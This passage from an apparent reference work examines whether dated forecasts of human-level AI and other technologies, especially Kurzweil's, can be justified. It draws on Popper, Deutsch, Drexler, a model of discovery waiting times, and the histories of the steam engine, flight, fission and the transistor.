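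The philosopher Karl Popper gave a more general reason to doubt dated forecasts in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was attacking historicism, his name for theories, such as Marxism, that claim to find laws of history. As Mises Wire summarizes his argument, the growth of knowledge influences the course of history, and nobody can predict by rational methods how knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the course of history.

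Popper thought the claim that we cannot predict future scientific knowledge was convincing as it stood. Anyone who could say today what scientists will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. *Can we predict the future course of history?* argues, for example, that a person who had a clear idea in 1957 of what the internet would be and how it would work would have been inventing it rather than predicting it.

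This argument applies to the content of a discovery but not always to its date. The planners of the Human Genome Project couldn't have written down the sequence in 1990, yet they predicted fairly accurately when they would have it. But nobody could have scheduled nuclear power in the same way before the discovery of fission.

Popper's argument therefore applies most strongly to new laws and design ideas, because anyone who could fully describe the missing piece would already have most of it. It applies less to system knowledge, provided that scientists know what to measure, and hardly at all to known means.

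Popper limited his conclusion to developments that the growth of knowledge may influence, and he allowed predictions of what will happen under stated conditions. The economics writer Samuel Brittan therefore claimed too much when he wrote, in a review that Routledge quotes, that Popper's book "puts paid to all attempts at futurology". The philosopher Richard McDonough argues that Popper refuted only certain forms of historicism. Popper's argument also does not rule out Kurzweil's trend view, which involves no claim about the content of any future discovery.

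Popper's book also contains a stronger argument against Kurzweil's forecasts. Popper distinguished laws, which hold everywhere, from trends, which last only as long as the conditions behind them. He wrote that a population can grow for centuries and the trend can still change within a decade. Anyone who extends a trend should therefore explain what keeps it going and why that will continue. Allen and Greaves similarly objected that the law of accelerating returns isn't a physical law. Kurzweil answered by comparing it to the laws of thermodynamics. But physicists can explain why the behaviour of molecules averages out, and they can test the explanation on any gas. Kurzweil has a rough explanation of this kind for computing, but much less of one for discoveries about the brain.

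### Deutsch's missing idea

David Deutsch applied Popper's philosophy to AI in a 2012 essay for the magazine Aeon. He argued that human-level AI must be possible, because the laws of physics let a general-purpose computer simulate any physical object, including a brain. But he thought that researchers had made no progress towards it in six decades, because they had no theory of what a mind does. He compared hoping to reach human-level AI with existing methods to expecting skyscrapers to fly if people build them tall enough. Following Popper, Deutsch holds that people learn about the world by guessing at explanations and then criticising and testing them, rather than by generalising from experience. He argued that nobody knows how a mind comes up with new explanations, and that programmers won't know what to write until somebody does.

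If Deutsch is right, no amount of money or computing power will produce human-level AI by existing methods. But his argument leaves the date open. At the end of the essay he agrees with the optimists that only a single idea may be missing, though he thinks it would have to be one of the best ideas anyone has ever had. His reason resembles Kurzweil's genome argument. In his view, humans can create explanations and apes can't, and the genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees is small, so the missing piece can't be very long.

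The weak point in Deutsch's argument is the assumption that builders need the theory first. Evolution produced human minds without any theory. Deutsch could reply that evolution took an extremely long time, but then the dispute is about how quickly people can find a working design without a theory. AI developers have since searched for such a design on an enormous scale.

### How many discoveries?

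The following model is this reference's own illustration, and neither side has proposed it. Suppose that a goal requires k discoveries, one after another, and that each arrives at random at a constant rate of λ per year. The wait for one discovery then follows an exponential distribution, the same one that describes how long a radioactive atom takes to decay. The total wait is the sum of k such waits, which follows a gamma distribution:

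mean = k/λ

standard deviation = √k/λ

relative spread = standard deviation / mean = 1/√k

The relative spread shrinks as k grows because long waits and short waits tend to cancel out. This is Kurzweil's averaging argument in miniature.

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil predicted that human-level AI was 24 years away. Only the number of discoveries varies in the table below. The mean wait stays at 24 years, so his forecast is right on average in every row.

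| Discoveries needed in sequence (k) | Average wait for each | Relative spread | 90% range for the total wait | Chance of finishing within two years of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 years | 100% | 1 to 72 years (2006 to 2077) | 6% |
| 4 | 6 years | 50% | 8 to 47 years (2013 to 2052) | 13% |
| 10 | 2.4 years | 32% | 13 to 38 years (2018 to 2043) | 21% |
| 100 | 3 months | 10% | 20 to 28 years (2025 to 2033) | about 60% |

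A forecast of 2029 that is right on average is nearly worthless if human-level AI needs only Deutsch's single idea, but quite good if it needs a hundred modest advances. Both sides can therefore be right about how discovery works. Kurzweil's method suits a technology that needs many small advances, while Allen and Greaves's objection applies to one that needs a few indispensable ones. They still have to settle which kind human-level AI is, and they can't do that from a graph of past computing power.

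A forecaster could also learn much more along the way if many discoveries were needed. With a hundred to make, researchers should have made about 88 by 2026, and anyone keeping count could have corrected the forecast date. A single discovery offers no such count, and if the wait for it is exponential, the time already spent waiting doesn't change the expected time remaining. If the discovery hadn't been made by 2026, the expected further wait would still be 24 years, and the chance of making it by 2029 would be about 12%.

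The complexity brake mainly changes the average wait. If each of the hundred discoveries takes 1% longer than the one before, the average wait for all hundred rises from 24 years to about 41. If better tools make each one 1% quicker than the one before, as Kurzweil would expect, it falls to about 15. The relative spread stays near 10% in both cases. The two averages are about a quarter of a century apart, but nobody in 2011 had measured progress in brain science well enough to detect a 1% change per discovery in either direction.

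### Alternative routes and unknown rates

The goal should arrive sooner if any one of several routes would lead to it. Suppose all three of Allen and Greaves's routes to the software are open and independent, and each needs a single discovery with a mean wait of 24 years. The mean wait for the first success is then 24/3, or eight years. If each route instead needs four discoveries, with the same total mean wait of 24 years, the mean for the first success is about 15 years and the 90% range is 6 to 26 years, compared with 8 to 47 for one route alone. Having alternatives mainly makes very long delays less likely, because every route would have to be slow at once.

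The routes may not be independent, though. If copying a brain, explaining it and designing a program from scratch all require the same insight into cognition, three routes are no better than one. Allen and Greaves's case therefore depends heavily on their strong claim that the software requires a prior understanding of cognition. If either that claim or Deutsch's claim about epistemology is true, every group trying to build human-level AI faces the same obstacle.

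The table also assumes that the forecaster knows the rate of discovery. A large number of discoveries averages out the luck in each one, but it doesn't average out a mistake about how fast they come. If discoveries arrive at half the expected rate, all hundred are late together, and the range moves from 20–28 years to 40–56. When the forecaster's estimate of the mean wait has a relative uncertainty of c, the formula becomes:

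(relative spread)² = c² + (1 + c²)/k

If c is 50%, the spread for a single discovery rises from 100% to 122%, which hardly matters because the forecast was already so vague. For a hundred discoveries, it rises from 10% to 51%. The spread can't fall below c, however many discoveries there are.

Kurzweil's date for matching the brain with $1,000 of hardware slipped by about eight years for this reason, even though he had a century of measurements to work from. Nobody has a comparable record for discoveries about the cortex or ageing, so forecasters in those fields have to guess both how many discoveries remain and how quickly they will come.

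## The case that technology needs no new fundamental knowledge

The time a discovery takes affects Kurzweil's forecast dates only if the technology has to wait for it. Some historians of technology think that inventors seldom wait for scientists, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun has defended neural networks on similar grounds. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea of nanotechnology, thinks scientists already know the physical laws that matter for most machines, so engineers can work out what they could build with better tools. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used similar reasoning to argue that people could copy the brain without explaining how it thinks.

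### Technology built on technology

In *Is Technology Historically Independent of Science* (1965), Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, studied statistically how scientists and engineers use each other's publications. Scientists cite the recent papers they build on, so a historian can follow the references from one discovery to the next. Engineers' work is much harder to trace this way, because they gain more from a working product than from a published paper and often have commercial reasons for secrecy. They build mostly on earlier machines, and the science they use is largely what they learned as students, so it is already old when they apply it.

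Price concluded that science and technology are fairly independent but influence each other, like dancing partners. *The Interplay between Science and Technology*, a chapter in a handbook of philosophy, counts this among the first alternatives to the view that science dominates technology. Econlib (2012) quotes the sociologist Michael Mulkay making the same claim, that science builds mainly on past science and technology develops "primarily on the basis of past technology".

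Brooks (1994), in *The relationship between science and technology*, cites two surveys on how science reaches engineers. In one, 650 research executives in 130 industries rated the academic sciences both for the skills they gave people and for their research results. Executives in 44 industries rated physics highly for skills, but physics came almost last for the direct usefulness of its results. The other survey, in 1964, covered about 1,900 scientists with doctorates who worked in industry on solid-state physics and electronics. Only 2.5% had trained in solid-state physics, and most came from other branches of physics, chiefly nuclear.

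Companies in these fields apparently needed people with scientific skills more than they needed the latest discoveries. The exception was biology and medicine, where the executives valued research results about as much as skills. This makes Price's argument harder to apply to ageing.

Price (1964) himself distinguished two kinds of technology in *Le progrès des sciences et celui des techniques*. The "Low Technology" of farming, tanning and metalwork changed slowly until the Industrial Revolution, while the "High Technology" of astrolabes, automata and clocks, he thought, interacted strongly with science. Computer chips and brain scanners have much more in common with High Technology than with Low Technology.

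Brooks similarly says that people can make important mechanical inventions without knowing much of the underlying science, but that most electrical, chemical and nuclear inventions come from people with considerable scientific training. He considers it rare for a discovery made with no use in mind to lead straight to a technology, as nuclear fission did. More often, somebody pays for research in a field that looks useful. Bell Labs studied semiconductors such as germanium because it hoped to replace the vacuum tubes in telephone repeaters, and that research produced the new knowledge needed to make the transistor.

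The biochemist Terence Kealey, a former Cambridge lecturer who became an adjunct scholar at the libertarian Cato Institute, used this kind of history in *The Economic Laws of Scientific Research* to argue that free markets have done far more for science and innovation than governments have. In his account, technology grows mainly out of earlier technology. *A Science Funding Contrarian*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains his further claim that this process produces whatever science technology needs without any government involvement. The science writer Matt Ridley, quoted in Klein's *Science, Technology, and Public Funding* (2015), builds on Kealey. Ridley calls scientific breakthroughs the effect of technological change and not its cause, and gives the steam engine as an example.

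Kealey's argument helps Kurzweil less than it first seems to, because Kealey claims only that whoever needs the science will get it, not that technology needs no science. He also thinks that countries spend a larger share of their income on research as they grow richer, partly because complex economies draw more heavily on formal science and technology. If so, building nanobots should take more science than building looms did. Demand for a technology also isn't enough to predict when it will arrive, since people have wanted to stop ageing for thousands of years.

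The economist Paul David (1997) reviewed Kealey's book in *From Market Magic to Calypso Science Policy* and concluded that its case for extreme laissez-faire in science is "analytically without foundation". Somebody could accept that conclusion about policy and still agree with Price about where technology comes from. But Price's evidence concerns what engineers usually need, and Kurzweil's forecasts could depend on the exceptions.

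### Exploratory engineering

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Drexler agrees with Popper that nobody can predict the content of new science, but he calls predicting the details of future technology "merely difficult". His example is the Voyager spacecraft. While its cameras were still only ideas and drawings, scientists used the principles of optics to calculate how good its pictures of Saturn's rings would be. They couldn't predict what the pictures would show, and they were surprised by what they saw.

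Exploratory engineering extends this kind of calculation to machines that nobody can build yet. The method works roughly as follows:

1. Start from physical laws that have survived a great deal of testing. They needn't be the last word, because a better theory that gives nearly the same results won't change the answer. Engineers still plan spaceflights with Newton's theory of gravity, although Einstein's has replaced it.
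2. Choose a design that is easy to analyse, even if it isn't the best one. In his later book *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler designed tiny mechanical computers with sliding rods. He expected electronic ones to be faster, but he could calculate the behaviour of rods with more confidence.
3. Leave a margin for error. An engineer doesn't have to know the exact stress in a bridge cable, or the exact stress that would break it, as long as the first is certainly below the second.
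4. Work out how to get there from existing tools. Each set of tools builds the next, and every stage has to rest on established principles, though the whole sequence may take many years.

If a design passes, the engineer can conclude that a machine at least that good is possible, though the one people eventually build may look completely different.

Drexler points out that few engineers considered space stations before rockets reached orbit, although the principles were clear enough. The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had published the most important one, the rocket equation, in 1903:

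Δv = vₑ ln(m₀/m₁)

Δv is the speed the rocket gains, vₑ is the speed of its exhaust, and m₀ and m₁ are its masses with full and empty tanks. In modern figures, getting to orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Burning hydrogen with oxygen, which Tsiolkovsky proposed, gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second. The rocket must therefore weigh e^(9.4/4.4), or about 8.5, times as much full as empty, so propellant must make up 88% of its mass at launch. That is difficult but not absurd, and dropping empty stages on the way up makes it easier.

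A careful reader of Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation in 1903 could have concluded that spaceflight was possible, but could not have used the equation to work out whether it would take 20 years or 150. The Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit 54 years later, in 1957.

Drexler's best test of the method is Leonardo da Vinci. Leonardo understood geometry and levers, so he could design good gears, chain drives and ball bearings, although nobody could make the parts accurately enough for centuries. Ball bearings came into use about three hundred years after he proposed them. His flying machines could never have worked as he described them, because he couldn't calculate the forces on a wing without a science of aerodynamics. He was right that flight was possible, since birds do it, but he couldn't get a working design from their example.

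Drexler thinks that nanotechnology needs no new fundamental knowledge, because physicists already know the laws that govern atoms and bonds, and living cells are full of molecular machines. The chemist Richard Smalley disputed that the machines Drexler proposed could work. Even if Drexler is right about the machines, a robot that works inside a person also depends on how blood and the immune system react to it, and predicting that may require knowledge that scientists don't yet have.

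Engineers can sometimes avoid the need for new knowledge by changing the problem. When Drexler wrote the book, biochemists couldn't predict how a long natural protein would fold, and some had little hope of designing proteins any time soon. Drexler replied that predicting how natural proteins fold and designing new ones are different tasks. Natural proteins didn't evolve to fold in ways that scientists find easy to predict, but an engineer can choose a protein because its folding is predictable. Researchers had already designed some short chains that folded as planned. This is a good answer to Allen and Greaves's complexity brake when the engineer is free to choose the design, but a doctor treating ageing has to work with the patient's existing body.

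### Copying a brain without explaining it

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out a roadmap for copying a brain. Researchers would scan a preserved brain in enough detail to record its neurons and connections. Software would then turn the images into a model for a computer to run. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that copying a brain requires knowing how its parts behave, but not why their arrangement produces thought.

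That is still a good deal of system knowledge:

- which details matter, such as whether a model must include the chemistry inside each neuron or only its electrical signals;
- how each type of neuron and connection responds to what it receives;
- how to work out the strength of a living connection from an image of dead tissue;
- how connections change with experience, without which the copy couldn't form new memories.

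This is much of what Allen and Greaves meant when they said that an anatomical diagram of a bird wasn't enough to simulate its flight. Both sides agree that copying takes some knowledge of how the parts work, but they disagree about how much is needed and how hard it will be to get.

Armstrong and colleagues consider emulation one of the few convincing cases for reaching AI by grind. They think the best predictions probably come from models that break a problem into well-defined parts, and the roadmap separates scanning, interpretation and simulation, so researchers can measure progress on each. They also value evidence that comes before the final date, and they credit the emulation plan with testable predictions about the near and medium future. Armstrong worked at the same institute as Sandberg and Bostrom.

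The plan does reduce much of the problem to routine work. A laboratory that can scan one cubic millimetre of brain can estimate what it would cost to scan a million. The weak point is the first item on the list, computing power, because the amount needed depends heavily on which details of the brain matter. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating the brain as a network of simple spiking neurons would take about 10¹⁸ operations per second. Adding detailed electrical behaviour within each neuron raises that to about 10²², and adding its internal chemistry raises it to about 10²⁵. At the sixteen-month doubling time that Kurzweil now reports, computers would reach the middle figure about 18 years after the lowest, and the highest about 31 years after the lowest.

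Neuroscientists might settle the question by routine measurement, testing one type of cell after another until their models behave like living tissue. Or the models might keep failing because memory depends partly on a process that nobody has thought to measure. A forecaster could not then use equipment budgets to predict when somebody would think to measure it, just as budgets could not have predicted when somebody would look for the bacterium that causes stomach ulcers.

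### Why "possible" does not give a date

Nothing so far shows when any of these technologies will arrive. Drexler himself writes that engineers can't accurately predict when a technology will be developed. He compares technological progress to a race in which one can predict the finish line but not the runners' route or pace. He does expect companies and countries to push technology towards the limits of physical law as long as they keep competing. That would make many possible machines likely eventually, but we still couldn't predict even the century in which they would arrive.

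Drexler's examples show why it is so hard to predict when a technology will arrive. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman suggested that tiny machines could carry out chemical synthesis by putting atoms in place one at a time. He was right that nothing in physics forbade it, but he could not foresee when it would happen or what it would cost. Biochemists then learned to make DNA through chemical shortcuts instead. Physicists in the mid-1950s could similarly see that microcircuits were possible, but Drexler thinks nobody could have foreseen the complicated series of steps manufacturers would use to make them.

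Those steps were design ideas, and a version of Popper's argument applies to them. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky gives this version in his foreword to Drexler's book, writing that anyone who could see future technology in detail could probably build it much sooner. Drexler's contrast between unpredictable science and predictable engineering therefore holds only for whether a machine is possible. If somebody still has to think of the crucial design, its date is as hard to predict as the date of a discovery.

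Researchers who study invention haven't found a general pattern that would help forecasters. In *The structure of invention*, the economist W. Brian Arthur writes that some inventions emerge from years of trial and a series of inadequate versions, while others seem to come from nothing. He quotes the historian Edward Constant's judgement that attempts at a general account of technological change have "foundered" on its diversity. A forecaster can watch a gradual invention getting closer but has no such warning of a sudden one.

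AI is the clearest case of people thinking a problem needed only more work when it needed new ideas. In 1955 John McCarthy, Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer project at Dartmouth College. They thought ten people could make a significant advance in two months on at least one of several problems, including getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They already had computers and weren't waiting for new physics. Armstrong and colleagues judge the proposal well thought out and better grounded than any rival forecast of its day, since the four had long experience turning complex problems into simple models. The forecast was still badly wrong. The group had assumed that because they understood a concept informally, they could write it down precisely enough for a machine.

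Later forecasters didn't converge on a date. Armstrong and colleagues examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made from 1950 to 2012. The predicted dates up to 2100 had a standard deviation of 26 years for experts and 27 for everybody else. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction, as Kurzweil's 2005 book does.

A technology can arrive late even when its design is complete. The space shuttle needed no new physics and was clearly possible, but Drexler notes that forecasts of its first launch were off by several years and forecasts of its cost by billions of dollars. Brooks reproduces a typical breakdown of the effort behind a new product, in which research and basic invention account for only 5 to 10% and preparing to manufacture it accounts for 40 to 60%. Delays in preparing for manufacture are usually shorter than the wait for a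 missing idea, though, and managers can foresee them. Armstrong and colleagues think people estimate this kind of work quite well if the project is someone else's.

The technology-first view removes one reason to expect a long wait for human-level AI. If human-level AI doesn't require a theory of the mind, it doesn't have to wait for neuroscience, which progresses slowly. A forecaster who accepts this should give more probability to early dates, including 2029. But if a design idea is still missing, the forecast is as vague as it would be if a scientific discovery were missing.

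### Which of Kurzweil's claims this supports

The technology-first view supports Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI more than his other forecasts. Brains exist, so matter can evidently be arranged to think. The history of technology gives no reason to assume Allen and Greaves's claim that the builders of a thinking machine must first understand human thought. That history supports Kurzweil's belief that AI could arrive before neuroscientists explain the brain, but it doesn't support his date of 2029 over 2019 or 2060.

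Drexler's method supports the claim that known physics permits very small machines. It doesn't show that Kurzweil's nanobots would work safely in human blood, or give any reason to expect them in the 2030s. Kurzweil bases that date on trends in size and cost, which measure progress toward nanobots only if engineers already know what they are trying to shrink.

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 paper "Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" also supports Kurzweil's claim that people could copy a mind without a theory of how it thinks. But their plan depends on knowledge about neurons that nobody had at the time, and they couldn't predict when researchers would get it.

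The case is weakest for longevity escape velocity. No law of physics prevents doctors from repairing an old body, and they can discover useful drugs by trial and error. But they can't redesign the body to make it easier to understand, and medicine is one of the few fields in which industry relies on new research results as much as on trained people. Brooks adds that judging whether a technology is safe usually takes deeper scientific knowledge than inventing it did. A company might therefore stumble on a treatment for ageing by 2032 without knowing how it will affect people after twenty years.

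The Singularity that Kurzweil forecasts for 2045 depends on AI, nanobots and brain interfaces all arriving on time. Drexler's arguments make those technologies more believable, but Kurzweil has to get the year by extrapolating his trends.

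## What the history of invention shows

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of an English coal mine in 1712, more than a century before physicists could explain how heat does work. Matt Ridley and others who hold the technology-first view cite this example. But other important inventions had to wait for a scientific discovery, and even Newcomen's engine relied on one made less than seventy years earlier.

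### Steam engines

In the first century, Hero of Alexandria described a hollow ball that spun as steam escaped from it. Newcomen's engine instead let steam into a cylinder beneath a piston and then sprayed in cold water. The steam condensed and left a partial vacuum, and the outside air pushed the piston down.

This works because air pushes surprisingly hard. Evangelista Torricelli, a follower of Galileo, argued in 1644 that the atmosphere has weight. Within about ten years Otto von Guericke, the mayor of Magdeburg, was pumping air out from under a piston and using the atmosphere to lift heavy loads. In 1690 the French physicist Denis Papin described a small cylinder in which condensing steam replaced the air pump, but he never turned it into a useful engine.

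The force on the piston is the air pressure multiplied by the piston's area:

F = pA

The cylinder of Newcomen's 1712 engine was about 53 centimetres across. With a perfect vacuum under the piston, the atmosphere would have pressed down on it with a force of about 2.3 tonnes. The actual vacuum was far from perfect, but good enough to work a mine pump.

Historians know very little about what Newcomen had read. Crawford (2018) repeats a story that the physicist Robert Hooke wrote to Newcomen in 1703 and advised him to drive the piston by vacuum alone, but historians haven't found the letters.

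Engineers might even have invented the steam engine without Torricelli's work on air pressure. In 1615 the French engineer Salomon de Caus described a fountain made of sealed copper vessels partly filled with water. The midday sun heated the vessels and forced water up through the fountain. At night the vessels cooled and drew in more water from a cistern below. De Caus explained this by the old doctrine that nature does not allow empty space. The doctrine was wrong, but he could still use it to predict correctly that cooling would make the water rise. In the 1690s Thomas Savery built a steam pump that used the same effect, and a tinkerer could conceivably have gone from garden fountains to mine engines by trial and error.

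The old doctrine couldn't tell anyone where the effect would stop. The atmosphere can hold up a column of water only to the height

h = p/(ρg) = 101,000 / (1,000 × 9.8) ≈ 10.3 metres

where ρ is the density of water and g is the acceleration due to gravity. In practice Savery's pump could draw water up less than nine metres, so a deep mine would have needed the whole apparatus far underground.

In the 1760s James Watt, then an instrument maker at the University of Glasgow, did an experiment and was astonished to find that steam could bring about six times its own weight of cold water to the boil. The chemist Joseph Black explained to him that water absorbs a great deal of heat when it turns into steam and releases it when it condenses. Newcomen's engine wasted heat because the spray of cold water that condensed the steam also cooled the cylinder at every stroke. Watt condensed the steam in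 a separate vessel so the cylinder could stay hot.

Crawford thinks that Black's theory led directly to the separate condenser. Watt later denied this, although he said Black's way of reasoning and experimenting had helped him a great deal. Crawford's other example is more convincing. Richard Trevithick wanted to build a small high-pressure steam engine, and he asked the mathematician Davies Giddy how much power he would lose by letting the used steam escape into the air. Giddy answered at once that the loss would be one atmosphere of pressure. An engine running at several atmospheres could lose one and still run, so Trevithick could leave out the condenser.

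A general theory of engines came later still. The French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out in 1824 that no engine can turn all its heat into work. But John Lienhard explains in the University of Houston's *Mysterious Heat* that Carnot still thought heat passed through an engine as water passes through a waterwheel, with just as much coming out as went in. Thermodynamics, the science of heat and work, found a solid footing only after 1850. In its modern form, Carnot's limit on efficiency is

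η = 1 − T_cold/T_hot

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100°C and a condenser at 30°C, the limit is about 19%. Newcomen's engines turned perhaps 1% of the coal's energy into work, so their builders could improve them many times over before they came anywhere near a limit they didn't know about.

The steam engine therefore only partly supports the view that technology comes before science. Nobody needed thermodynamics to build one, but the people who worked towards it, from Guericke to Papin, were following up a recent discovery in the physics of air.

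### Wings and propellers

The Wright brothers began with other people's numbers. To calculate how much a wing would lift, they used a standard formula of their day:

L = k S V² C

Here L is the lift in pounds, S is the wing area in square feet and V is the airspeed in miles per hour. C depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k is a constant for air. The Wright brothers took C from the tables of the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal, and for k they used 0.005, an eighteenth-century figure. Their gliders of 1900 and 1901 lifted much less than the brothers had calculated. Wilbur was so discouraged in 1901 that he told his brother people would not fly for fifty years.

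That autumn the brothers built a wind tunnel out of a wooden box and a fan. They tried up to 200 miniature wings in it and carefully measured several dozen, using balances made from bicycle spokes and old hacksaw blades. They calculated from their glider flights that k was closer to 0.0033, so the usual value had overstated lift by about half. Their 1902 glider, designed from their own tables, flew well. In December 1903, two years after Wilbur's gloomy forecast, they flew a powered aeroplane.

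Mathematicians were only beginning to explain lift. Martin Kutta in Germany and Nikolai Zhukovsky in Russia independently arrived, between 1902 and 1906, at the formula

L′ = ρVΓ

where L′ is the lift on each metre of wing, ρ is the density of the air, V is the airspeed and Γ measures how strongly the air circulates around the wing. It describes an idealised wing with no tips. Designers had to wait until about 1918 for Ludwig Prandtl to produce a theory that worked well for real wings. The Wrights knew nothing of Kutta's work and managed perfectly well without it.

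Drexler blamed the failure of Leonardo's flying machines on the lack of a science of aerodynamics. The Wrights had little of that science either, but they could measure the forces they couldn't calculate. They also knew ordinary mechanics, and they designed their propellers by treating each blade as a wing moving in a spiral.

Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian of engineering, describes a later example in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). Between 1916 and 1926, William Durand and Everett Lesley tested model propellers in a wind tunnel at Stanford. Theories of the propeller existed, but designers couldn't rely on them to choose a propeller. Durand and Lesley changed one feature of the blades at a time, such as their width or pitch, and recorded the thrust and the power needed to turn them. Vincenti calls this method parameter variation and argues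 that it let engineers work without a useful theory.

The method still needed some physics, because a small model is useful only if its results apply to a full-sized propeller. For propellers of the same shape, the thrust is roughly

T = ρ n² D⁴ C_T(J), where J = V/(nD)

D is the diameter, n is the number of turns per second and V is the aircraft's speed. C_T is a number that depends mainly on J, so an engineer can measure it on a model and use it for a propeller several times larger. Physicists get relations like this from the units of the quantities involved, without knowing how the air flows around a blade.

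Wing and propeller data are system knowledge that routine measurement can supply, and somebody with a wind tunnel could have scheduled the work. But flight also needed design ideas, and the Wrights' main one was to steer by twisting the wings while using a rudder to keep the aircraft from swinging sideways. A forecaster could not have used measurements to predict when somebody would think of that.

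### Nuclear energy

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good reason to doubt it. Physicists could release energy by firing particles at nuclei, but so few particles hit a nucleus that the experiments always used far more energy than they released.

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon thought of a way around the problem. Suppose that a nucleus absorbed one neutron and released two. Each of those could set off another nucleus, and the reaction would keep itself going. If each neutron leads on average to k more, then after g generations there are

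N = N₀kᵍ

neutrons. With k equal to 2, a single neutron becomes about 10²⁴ after eighty generations, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out.

Szilard was right about how a nuclear chain reaction would work, but he didn't know which element could sustain one, and for several years he investigated the wrong ones. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained their result within weeks. In 1939 several groups showed that each split nucleus releases more than one neutron. Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942, not quite four years after the discovery.

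Most of the work in those four years was engineering and measurement, backed by an enormous wartime budget. Some of the measurements were crucial. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many, and graphite works if it is pure enough. German physicists tested impure graphite, concluded that graphite wouldn't work and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. They knew about fission as early as anybody else, but they never got a reactor running.

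Before nuclear fission was discovered in 1938, nobody had a sound basis for predicting when people would learn to release atomic energy, but a guess could still have been right. In a novel published in 1914, H. G. Wells had a scientist discover how to do it in 1933, only five years too early. Wells had no trend line or calculation that could have given him that year. A correct date in a forecaster's record therefore doesn't prove that the forecaster had a good reason for choosing it.

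After fission was discovered in 1938, physicists could say what they needed to measure and roughly what a reactor would require. But knowing the physics doesn't always lead to a working device within a few years. Hans Bethe worked out how fusion powers the stars in 1939, but nobody yet sells electricity from a fusion plant.

### The transistor

Crystals were useful in radio long before anyone could explain how they worked. In 1874 Ferdinand Braun found that some crystals let current flow more easily in one direction than in the other. By the early twentieth century, radio operators were using this to detect signals, touching a fine wire to a lump of mineral and moving it until they found a spot that worked.

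In the early 1920s the Russian technician Oleg Losev got crystals to amplify radio signals, which is the main thing a transistor does. But his crystals were unreliable, and nobody could explain why one spot on a crystal amplified and the next didn't. Vacuum tubes, which engineers understood much better, soon surpassed his invention.

In 1931 the British physicist Alan Wilson used quantum mechanics to explain why some solids conduct electricity, some don't, and semiconductors such as germanium come in between. At Bell Labs in 1945, William Shockley relied on this kind of theory to design an amplifier in which an electric field would control the current through a semiconductor. It should have worked, but he could detect no effect. In 1946 his colleague John Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped at the surface were shielding the inside from the field. Bardeen and Walter Brattain's experiments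 to test this idea led them to the first transistor in December 1947.

Bardeen and Brattain didn't fully understand the first transistor when they made it. They thought the important current flowed mainly along the surface of the germanium. Shockley realised it could also flow through the interior, and in January 1948 he used this to design a different and much more practical transistor. It took Bell Labs until about 1950 to make one.

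Advances in theory and in devices therefore alternated. The group used quantum mechanics to choose which materials to study and to interpret failed experiments, but they didn't learn from it that two fine metal contacts on a piece of germanium would amplify a signal. In 1931 a forecaster who knew Wilson's theory could have said that controlling currents in solids might be possible, but not that it would take sixteen years.

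### How far people can get without understanding

Losev's amplifier fits an argument by Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern University. In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), Mokyr separates knowledge of how the world is from instructions for doing things. The epistemic base of a set of instructions is what people know about why it works. This base can be very narrow, as when a cook follows a recipe knowing only that it worked last time.

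Mokyr argues that people can use a technique that rests on a narrow base of knowledge but have trouble improving it, because they can't tell why it fails or how to adapt it to new uses. They have to rely on trial and error, and many of their attempts could never have worked. He thinks this is why so many inventions before about 1800 led to a burst of progress and then little more. On his account, the Industrial Revolution kept going because the base of knowledge kept widening.

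Edward Jenner showed in 1796 that infecting people with cowpox protected them from smallpox. He didn't know why, since nobody knew that viruses existed. Doctors spread his method around the world, but they couldn't make a vaccine against any other disease, because they knew of no other disease with such a mild relative. A new human vaccine came only in 1885, when Louis Pasteur used one against rabies. By then he and others had spent decades connecting diseases with microbes, and he had learned to weaken infectious agents in the laboratory.

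A wider base of knowledge doesn't even have to be correct to be useful. De Caus correctly inferred from a false theory of the vacuum that a cooling vessel would draw in water. But it's hard to know in advance where a false theory will give wrong predictions.

Steam engines fit the argument less neatly. From 1811 the mine engineers of Cornwall published monthly figures for how much water each engine raised per bushel of coal. Everyone could see which engines did best and copy them. The average performance roughly tripled by the 1840s, before anybody had a sound theory of heat. Trial and error can evidently go a long way when the trials are frequent, the results are easy to measure and people share them. Doctors in 1800 had none of these advantages when they wanted a second vaccine. (Whether deep learning is more like Cornish engines or like early vaccination comes up later.)

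### Project Hindsight

Anyone can pick examples to support either side, so in the 1960s two American government agencies tried counting cases. The Defense Department went first, ordering a large study in July 1965 of what it was getting for its research money. For *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 weapons and other pieces of military equipment, including nuclear missiles, torpedoes, sea mines, a radar and a transport aircraft.

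Each team worked backwards from a weapon, going through its drawings and documents and talking to its designers to find anything that the designers of earlier equipment for the same job hadn't used. When an engineer named the person or paper behind a new component, the team went to that source and repeated the process until it reached whoever had the original idea. The teams counted "events", each of which was a new idea together with the work that first showed whether it was feasible. They recorded 710, which they thought was between a third and a half of what a longer search would have found.

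They classed 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Nearly all of the science had a practical purpose too. Only 0.3% of the events, or about two out of 710, came from research not directed at a practical problem.

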